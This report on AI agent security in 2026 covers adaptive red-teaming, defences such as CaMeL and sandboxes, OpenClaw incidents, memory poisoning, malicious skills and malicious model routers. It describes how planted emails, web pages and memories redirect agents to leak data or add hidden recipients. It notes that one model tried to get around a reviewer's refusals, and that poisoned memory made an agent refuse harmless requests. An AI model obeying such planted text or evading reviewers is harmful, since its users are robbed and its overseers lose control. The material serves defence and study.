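OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model proposes malicious text, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the text and tries again. During training, it earns rewards for successful attacks. OpenAI then trains the agent's model to resist the attacks that worked. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

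OpenAI sees an advantage in this method because outside attackers cannot read the agent's reasoning. The method also answers a criticism from Nasr and colleagues, who found that training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. They noted that earlier work on image classifiers had achieved meaningful robustness by generating new attacks during training. That robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

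Companies usually add classifiers that examine incoming content or the agent's proposed actions. VentureBeat reports that in coding tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, an adaptive attack program succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the model alone and 2.09% with these safeguards. In browser tests with professional attackers, the success rate was about 31% before safeguards, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of security on another.

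Results published in the second half of 2026 were much better:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacks, counted per query | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
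| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | About 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards |

The OpenAI figures come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's account of Anthropic's system card for that model. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

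Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, has a benchmark that draws on a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark's test of GPT-6 Astra used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attacks aimed at harms such as stealing or deleting data and making unauthorised payments.

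These are strong attacks, but people wrote them before the test, so reusing them cannot show what an attacker could achieve by studying GPT-6 Astra itself. Nasr and colleagues had warned about this kind of evaluation. OpenAI's automated attacker does adapt, but the company also uses that general approach to train its models, so the result may overstate how well GPT-6 Astra resists attackers with different methods. The two companies' Gray Swan scores may also come from different sets of attacks, so they are weak evidence that one model is safer than the other.

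The browser result for Opus 5 depends partly on safeguards around the model, as Anthropic's later tests of Claude in Chrome showed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can be a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

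1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's two per-query rates as well.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Going from 3.77% to 0.21% therefore gives substantial protection against an attacker with 100 attempts but much less against one with 1,000.

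Real attempts are rarely independent. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones and gains little from further attempts at the hard ones. In an extreme case, a model that always failed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest would still have a 1% failure rate after 100 attempts.

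The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance each time. Measuring repeated attempts is therefore more informative than calculating from a single rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on what the company counts as one attempt. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. Anthropic's test attacker had already tried and combined many known techniques, so using 1% in the formula as the success rate of a single attempt would overstate the danger.

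An attacker can also send the same message to many people. If a message succeeded against 0.21% of agents and a million agents read it, it would hijack about 2,100 on average, whether or not the agents' outcomes were independent. The company could block the message after the first reports, but some of the damage would already have happened.

### Separating control from data

Another approach prevents outside text from determining which actions the agent takes. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, in which one model could use tools and another read untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a more complete system called CaMeL.

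With CaMeL, the earlier request to find an invoice and add its due date to the calendar would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, gets the due date and creates a calendar entry. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and fetches the invoice.
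3. A *quarantined* model reads the invoice and returns the due date in a fixed format. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the date with its source and with who may see it. Anything the program computes from the date inherits those labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules written in code. If a call would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.
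6. If the rules allow it, the interpreter creates the calendar entry.

Instructions in the invoice to forward other mail could mislead the quarantined model, but that model could not send anything. The instructions also could not add a forwarding step to the program, because the privileged model had written it without reading the invoice.

The labels deal with a weakness in the two-model design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in a colleague's notes. The program is supposed to send the report, but an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address. CaMeL's interpreter records where the address came from and who may read the report, so a suitable rule can stop the email. Microsoft's FIDES system also tracks the flow of information to prevent such attacks.

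On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The first version of the CaMeL paper, published three months earlier, reported 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text as an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

CaMeL's "provable" guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right, and someone has to write and maintain those rules. CaMeL controls actions and the movement of data but does not check whether text is true. It can stop an invoice from triggering an unrelated action, but a false due date would still end up in the calendar, and a document could still produce a misleading summary. Debenedetti and colleagues also identify ways small amounts of information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program carries out a certain step.

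Some tasks do not suit the design. For example, a user might ask an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests. The privileged model cannot plan the work without reading the email, but reading it would give the email's author control over the plan. Coding agents often have a similar problem, because they decide what to do next after reading an error message or an unfamiliar file.

### Limiting combined powers

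A simpler option is to limit which powers an agent has at the same time. Meta published its *Agents Rule of Two* on 31 October 2025. The rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate outward.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions, or it must have some other reliable check. Alternatively, the user can start a new session with an empty context before giving the agent the third property.

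Meta's examples include a research agent that can read any web page and send requests to any site. It runs in a browser without the user's logins, so a malicious page has little private data to steal. Another agent can access and change a company's internal systems, but it receives text only from trusted authors.

Unlike the lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two also covers attacks that don't steal data. For example, the Gemini assistant that switched on a boiler had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision.

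Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties as safe. An agent without private data can still cause harm if strangers' text can make it change things. Meta then revised the label to "lower risk". Memory can also carry a stranger's text into a later session that supposedly has no untrusted input, so a developer has to count that memory as untrusted or clear it.

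OpenAI announced a stricter setting for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI describes it as an optional setting for users at higher risk. It switches off or restricts certain tools regardless of the model's output, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*.

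In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and cannot use Agent Mode or Deep Research, as Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode* explains. These limits would have prevented the ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research even if the model had followed every instruction in the malicious email. However, they do not stop planted text from distorting an answer, and the user loses the features that make ChatGPT an agent.

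OpenAI also introduced warning labels for features with "Elevated Risk". Fortune (2025) describes two less drastic options in Atlas. In "logged out mode", the agent works without the user's accounts, while "Watch Mode" keeps users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Logged out mode sets a fixed limit on the agent's access, but Watch Mode depends on the user noticing a problem.

### Sandboxes

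A *sandbox* is an environment in which the operating system limits the files a program can use and the addresses it can contact. Unlike a trained model, it does not need to detect an attack. If the developer's access keys are outside the sandbox, the agent cannot read them there, even if a malicious document tricks it into trying.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts both file and network access. Without the network restriction, an agent could send out any private file it was allowed to read, and without the file restriction, it might change other software on the computer and use that software to get around the network restriction.

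The right limits depend on the task, and developers can set them too loosely. A coding agent usually needs to contact GitHub, so restricting which addresses it can contact would probably not have stopped the attacks that leaked keys through GitHub comments. A sandbox around only the agent would not have stopped the IDEsaster attacks that made the code editor run a program. A sandbox on a laptop also cannot limit what an agent does in the user's cloud accounts, because the agent changes those by sending ordinary requests to the service. The services have to set those limits, either directly or through the tokens they issue.

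### How people approve actions

Many agents ask for approval before they do something risky. This works only if the user can see what will happen and pays attention. In the WhatsApp demonstration of 2025, the user had to scroll sideways in the approval window to see the stolen messages. People may also stop reading the requests if they get too many, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily overlook the rare dangerous one. When Anthropic's own staff used the sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%.

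Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Such interruptions can save a coding project from a mistake, but they may come too late to stop the agent from sending an email.

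Older research suggests that people heed some browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They continued past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and fake websites. The design and subject of a warning seem to matter a great deal. These findings may not carry over to agents, because a browser usually shows a warning when it has detected a problem, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times during normal work.

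Some companies now use models to decide which actions need a person's attention. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that when this reviewer refused a command in tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In Anthropic's tests of a similar system for Claude Code, the reviewing model missed 17% of actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, though the sample was only 52 real cases.

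Instructions about when to ask for approval helped some models much more than others. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. The instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and it leaked data no less often. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well approval stops an attacker.

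### Better models or fixed limits

Better models might make the risk tolerable even if attacks remain possible. Companies give employees access to email and bank accounts even though people fall for scams. OpenAI aims for users to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague". Recent figures support some optimism. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attacks become expensive and most fail, many criminals may turn to easier targets.

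A model can also make judgements that fixed rules cannot. A rule can limit how much an agent spends, but it cannot easily be written to detect a fake invoice. Strict limits also reduce what agents can do. CaMeL completes fewer tasks, and Lockdown Mode turns off useful features. Users who find these limits annoying may switch to a product without them.

People who accept only deterministic limits reply that a low attack success rate in a test is no guarantee against someone who chooses the time, place and wording of an attack. Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level if those scenarios were a random sample. But attackers look for the cases where the model fails. The comparison with employees is also flawed, because employees differ from one another, while millions of users may rely on identical copies of one model.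 A message that misleads one copy may mislead many others.

In their view, security should not depend on predicting how skilled the next attacker will be. If an agent has no permission to send money, an attacker cannot make it do so, whichever model the agent runs. David C's advice follows this reasoning, and the findings of Nasr and colleagues support it, since most of the defences they broke had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests.

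Supporters of better models can answer that many of those defences were small classifiers or models trained on fixed sets of attacks. The companies now train against attackers that adapt. They can also respond to attacks on deployed systems, while an outside attacker may get only a few attempts before a failed tool call reveals the attack. These arguments are reasonable, but a thief may need to succeed only once, and companies have published little evidence of how quickly they detect real attacks.

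The fixed limits also leave risks that depend on the model. An email assistant that cannot send anything can still give its user a false summary, and a rule that allows payments to known suppliers will not catch a false invoice from one of them. Supporters of fixed limits generally accept this because a false summary is usually easier to recover from than a stolen mailbox. They use rules to limit the worst outcome and rely on the model to make smaller errors less frequent.

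Most companies combine both approaches, but there is little evidence on how well the combinations work. Ling and colleagues found that existing defences do not combine well and that benchmarks rarely cover long tasks or agents with lasting memory. Judging by the late-2026 results, the risk may already be acceptable for work that is easy to check and undo, such as drafting a reply. The results do not justify giving an agent that reads strangers' messages unlimited power to move money or publish private files.

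## Early 2026: always-on agents on people's own computers

Browser and coding agents mostly work while someone is using them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in the last week of January 2026, runs all the time and takes requests through chat apps. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, published by the internet-scanning company Censys, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and settled on OpenClaw by the end of that week. It could work with email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery.

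### How OpenClaw is built

OpenClaw's client is a program called the *gateway*, which runs in the background on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine in a data centre. It receives the user's messages through a chat app, runs the agent loop and replies in the chat. The agent's context includes saved memories and information about the available skills. The gateway also carries out the agent's tool calls, which can include running commands on the computer.

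The model may run on the same machine or in the cloud. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that the gateway's control page, which the user opens in a browser, stores access keys for several AI services. By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to the page, and the project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for reaching it from elsewhere.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a small core that manages memory, plans tasks and runs them, extended by plugins from other developers. Users can turn off important protections, including the sandbox and plugin signature checks. Most additions come as skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. A skill runs with all the agent's privileges and can write directly to the agent's memory.

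### Why running locally did not make it private

Even with a local model, which sends nothing to a provider, OpenClaw still reads emails, web pages and chat messages from strangers.

The gateway also stores the credentials for many accounts in one place. One malicious skill on ClawHub, disguised as a weather tool, read OpenClaw's credentials file and sent its contents away. As with Recall in 2024, keeping data on the device did not protect it from other software there.

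Limiting the gateway to local connections blocked other computers but not the user's browser, which runs code from every website the user visits. Through the flaw known as ClawJacked, a malicious website could guess the password to a gateway on the visitor's computer and take control of the agent. IBM classes ClawJacked as indirect prompt injection, but guessing a password does not require misleading the model.

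A local model can be vulnerable in the same way. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's protection layer for OpenClaw. In August 2026, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that NemoClaw's network settings let websites reach the server running the user's local model. A website could then change the templates that shape the model's input and plant lasting instructions in them. The attack did not require private data to pass through a model provider.

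### MITRE's four investigations

In February, MITRE (2026) published a report on four early incidents. MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

**Exposed control interfaces (25 January).** A researcher found hundreds of control pages for real OpenClaw installations that their owners had left open to the public internet. The gateway trusted anyone who could open the page, so the researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file and give the agent orders through its chat window. This led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. MITRE's account describes no intrusions other than the researcher's.

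**A poisoned skill (26 January).** Researchers published a skill containing a hidden prompt that could make the agent run code on the user's computer. The agent followed the skill's instructions, and users trusted the marketplace's download count, which showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Hunto AI (2026) explains that the skill was harmless and that the researchers had inflated the count, which shows that popularity was easy to fake. Criminals were soon using the same marketplace. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake skills, presented as cryptocurrency trading tools, had appeared within days and infected computers.

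**Takeover through one link (1 February).** Clicking a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's whole computer within milliseconds. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was a form of cross-site request forgery in which the gateway accepted requests from the user's browser without checking that the user had made them. The attacker could then change the gateway's settings to turn off confirmations and run commands outside the sandbox. A researcher demonstrated the attack, and MITRE does not report that criminals used it.

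**Remote control after reading a web page (3 February).** The security company HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page, along with imitations of the special markers OpenClaw used to structure its model's input. The model treated the page's text as part of its own control scheme and called a tool that could run any command. The resulting script added instructions to the prompts for future sessions, after which the agent kept carrying out commands from the attacker's server. The gateway had accepted both the model's tool call and its own altered files. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated something similar in 2023 on a mock application they had built. HiddenLayer's attack was also only a demonstration, but it was on a product that thousands of people were using.

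MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique. Most are "demonstrated", but software supply chain attacks and data theft through an agent's tools are "realized", meaning attackers have used them. The ratings also cover use against other systems, so attackers may not have used a "realized" technique against OpenClaw.

### How memory poisoning works

HiddenLayer's attack lasted because it changed text that the agent would read again. *Memory poisoning* lasts for the same reason, but it changes the agent's ordinary memory. OpenClaw saves notes from web pages, users' commands and skills in the same way, without assigning them a trust level or an expiry date. When the gateway loads these notes in a later session, the model cannot distinguish between notes from the user and notes from a stranger's email.

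*ZoneClaw* (2026) tested this over two sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to read all unread email and save new information to memory. The emails include a false rule about who should receive certain messages, and the agent saves it along with three genuine facts. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email Sarah. The request doesn't mention other recipients, so the agent checks its memory, finds the false rule, which looks like an established procedure, and adds the attacker as a hidden recipient.

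The researchers also tried a monitor that checked each memory before the agent saved it. The monitor detected the change of recipient but accepted it because the email included a plausible reason involving compliance.

A poisoned memory can also stay inactive until a particular subject comes up. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) planted one through a single untrusted source, such as an email. When the user later discussed a sensitive subject, such as health or money, the memory made the agent send the information out. A user who tested the agent with everyday questions would probably have seen nothing wrong. Other attacks disrupt the agent's work. Deng and colleagues saved a false policy in OpenClaw's memory that made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions.

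Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, listed poisoned memory and the forged click in Claude for Chrome among four attacks published within about ten days in July 2026. The memory attack appears to be MemGhost, which *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) introduced. MemGhost is designed to make an agent save a false memory, leave it out of its reply, and act on it later. Because the attacker can send only one message and can't revise it, the researchers used a stand-in agent to train the program that writes the message.

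The researchers tested MemGhost mainly on OpenClaw and on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Callahan, in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor*, reports a success rate of 87.5% and says that every defence they tested failed. These included filtering the agent's input, using models trained to resist attacks and examining the record of the agent's actions.

That rate comes from the researchers' own benchmark and may not hold for every agent with a memory. Some coding agents rarely overwrite their memory files in response to outside text, but they may still follow a malicious entry already in them. Writing to memory and acting on it need separate defences, because blocking new entries does not stop an agent from following old ones.

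ChatGPT's false memories in 2024 worked on the same principle, but OpenClaw can also run commands on the user's computer, so a false memory can do more damage.

### What the skill audits found

In early February 2026 Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, or about 12%. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools, software updaters and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. Their documentation looked professional but included instructions to install another program first. On Macs, this was known malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency, and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

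These attacks relied on the user or the agent following installation instructions, so the skill itself could contain very little malicious code. The other six skills varied more. Two had working search features that opened a hidden backdoor when someone used them.

*ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills and found only 49, about 2%, that were "likely malicious". Koi searched for malware and stolen credentials, and once it had identified ClawHavoc's methods it could find hundreds of near-identical copies. *ClawdPwned* instead judged skills against OWASP's list of risks for language model applications. Its 49 include one that collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself, one that manipulated votes on Reddit, and one that put an attacker's content in the agent's memory.

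Different definitions cannot fully explain the gap, because *ClawdPwned* should have counted ClawHavoc's skills too. It may have collected its sample after ClawHub had removed many of them, or its method may have missed some. Neither percentage is a stable estimate of how dangerous the marketplace was, because one very active criminal could change the total within days.

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May, after the marketplace had begun checking skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. It reported five malicious skills that had passed these checks and were still available to download. This count is not an estimate of how many malicious skills remained.

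| Audit | Skills examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) | Malware, backdoors and theft of credentials |
| Koi, updated 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious (under 8%) | The same, including new kinds of fake skill |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious (2%) | Harmful behaviour judged against OWASP's list |
| Unit 42, February to May | No total given | 5 malicious | Skills still available despite screening |

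In Koi's update, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell because the marketplace grew faster.

Deng and colleagues cite a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community skills. That figure can't be compared with Koi's 12% for malicious skills, because a careless developer can write a vulnerable skill without intending harm.

### How malicious skills passed the checks

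Two of the five skills Unit 42 found posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. Their false installation instructions were almost the same as those of ClawHavoc, which had appeared in more than 300 earlier skills, but they used a new server and a different program to steal data. As of mid-May, ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

A third skill hid its malicious instructions in a file with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files above a certain size to save time. The security company JFrog exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

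The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered financial advice but fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation, much as the operator of a remote MCP server can change a tool's description. The last skill made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before the agents did and then profit from the public launch. A virus scanner would have trouble catching either scheme, because the harm came from making the agent serve someone other than its user.

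OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Koi and Unit 42's parent company both sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to publicise them. However, Koi and Unit 42 published detailed evidence for individual skills, and the marketplace acted on Unit 42's reports.

### Three counts of exposed machines

Reports in early 2026 gave very different counts of OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach, most often about 21,000, 63,000 or 135,000.

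The lowest count comes from Censys, which found 21,639 control pages on 31 January by searching for the page's title. The search used the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed pages that already had the new name. Most of the pages still required an access token, so a stranger could find them but not necessarily get in.

The figure of 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations came from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security. Its first count, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, was 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so the number of installations is not the number of machines. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the count kept rising after the first day and that a public dashboard updated it every 15 minutes. The Register's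 *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* then reported the count at the time of writing, and others repeated it as if it were fixed.

The 63,000 figure comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The blog's own search of Censys data found 63,070 installations on 31 March. The search covered only software labelled as OpenClaw on four ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections, so it would have missed a gateway whose owner had moved it to another port.

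| Figure | Date in 2026 | Who counted | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page |
| Over 135,000 | February | SecurityScorecard | Its own continuous scan |
| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | Software label on four ports |

CyberDesserts compares its result with SecurityScorecard's and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. The comparison is weak because the two scans used different data and may have counted installations differently. CyberDesserts's result is also nearly three times Censys's January figure. At a security conference that spring, a researcher from Cato Networks ran another Censys search and got almost 500,000, according to Claw Times. Because these results differ so much, they show only that tens of thousands of installations were visible at various times.

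They also don't show how many of those installations an attacker could take over. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% as vulnerable to attacks that run code remotely, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% were vulnerable in total. Neither percentage measures how many were actually attacked.

The counts mostly cover servers. CyberDesserts found about half of its installations on the cloud services of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A laptop behind a home router would not normally appear in these scans, but a malicious website could still have reached its gateway through CVE-2026-25253 or ClawJacked. Closing the port also removes an installation from the count, but leaves the agent's permissions, skills and credentials unchanged.

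### The project's fixes and what they leave

OpenClaw's developers patched ClawJacked on 26 February. On 23 April they fixed four more flaws, which the security company Cyera had named Claw Chain. According to ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, an attacker could combine the four to steal data, plant a backdoor and gain high-level control. The most severe, which involved the sandbox, scored 9.6 out of 10.

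According to Secure Blink, the marketplace first responded to the malicious skills by letting users report them. It then added the scanners VirusTotal and ClawScan, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Each scanner makes it harder to publish a known kind of malware, but the skills that passed in May show that a scanner's effectiveness depends heavily on what it reads and what it classifies as harmful.

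OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that it added a separate store for credentials and a new sandbox for untrusted code. However, the store does not encrypt the credentials on disk, so malware running under the user's account could still read them. The sandbox is off by default, so users who never change the settings don't benefit from it.

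In September the project published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the developers fixed all those they could act on. In several, permissions got lost as a request passed through many steps, or the agent used a different resource from the one that had been checked. An assistant that answers one question and stops rarely keeps using access that the user has withdrawn, but the auditors found that a long-running agent may do so unless it checks its permissions repeatedly.

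These repairs help only people who install them. Claw Times notes that OpenClaw has no central way to update or shut down every installation. A cloud provider can fix its assistant for everyone at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak.

Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly compared agents to the early web, telling 404 Media that nobody had yet worked out what the same-origin policy for agents should be. O'Reilly expected that better permissions and sandboxes would contain attacks, but saw a lasting trade-off between an agent's capabilities and its risks.

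Memory remains the clearest gap. In October, *ZoneClaw* found that standard OpenClaw still saved whatever seemed worth remembering without recording how much authority it should carry. *ZoneClaw* proposes dividing memory into zones so that a claim from an email does not carry the same authority as an instruction from the user. Without a safeguard like this, an owner who suspects that the agent has read a malicious message has to judge each saved note by its content.

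## Spring 2026: the connection between the agent and its model

When OpenClaw or a coding agent uses a cloud model, its context and the model's tool calls travel over the internet. The context can include private files, emails and any passwords they contain. Anyone who can change a tool call on its way back can choose what the agent does on the user's computer.

### Where the encryption ends

Clients encrypt this traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard that also protects web pages. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, so if the client connects directly to the model provider, nobody in between can read the messages.

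Many developers instead connect through a *router*, a service that passes requests to one or more model providers. A router gives developers one address and one access key for many models, and it can switch providers when one fails. Some routers sell access more cheaply, or in countries where it is otherwise hard to get. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined popular applications on OpenRouter, a large routing service. Of the 25 interactive applications that could use a custom connection, 23 let users supply their own key or the address of a router.

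A request through a router crosses two encrypted connections:

1. The client encrypts the request and sends it to the router.
2. The router decrypts it, chooses a provider, encrypts it again and sends it on.
3. The provider runs the model and returns the response to the router.
4. The router decrypts the response, encrypts it again and sends it to the client.

The router therefore has both the request and the response in plain text. An eavesdropper on an ordinary connection would have to break the encryption to read them, but the router does not, because the user has configured the client to treat the router as its destination.

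Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on the shopping site Taobao. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter. The developer chooses only the reseller and cannot see the rest of the chain, but every service in it can read and change the traffic.

### A correct answer, changed on the way back

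A malicious router can replace a command in a correct answer from the model. The altered tool call still has the right format, so the client runs it. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't depend on misleading the model, so training the model to resist planted instructions does not help.

Luo and colleagues tested this on coding tasks with a router they controlled. The router changed the model's code so that it still worked but contained a security flaw. On one set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests had the flaw. On real bug fixes from Django, a popular web framework, a hidden security check failed in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of normal ones. The Django result comes from only 60 runs, covering 12 bugs and five models. In both cases, a developer who relied on the tests would have accepted the flawed code.

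Defences against prompt injection gave limited protection. CaMeL, for example, has a model write a program before reading any outside text, but the defence works only if the program reaches the interpreter unchanged. Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded in 50.1% of tests once they had adapted it to CaMeL.

### What 428 routers did

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They then ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox and carried out every tool call that came back. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one an attacker controlled.

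The researchers also sent *canary credentials* through the routers. These are working keys that nobody else has a reason to use, so any later use shows that someone copied them.

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
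| Theft from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The two routers in the second row are also among the eight free ones above. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running without approvals on a project written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would probably have found nothing wrong with either.

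Liu and colleagues also studied how an honest router can expose its users. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions.

The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 internet addresses. Some intruders added the decoys to their own routing chains, which sent strangers' work through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions.

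In 401 of those 440 sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval. Users may have chosen this setting partly because of approval fatigue, but the traffic could not show their reasons. A criminal running the same decoys could have changed the commands in those sessions, and the developers' computers would have run them immediately.

### What the sample shows about routers in general

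The study shows that malicious routers exist and that people use them, but not how common they are. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the sample came from grey markets, where problems are most likely. The researchers did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter or the routers that large companies run for their staff.

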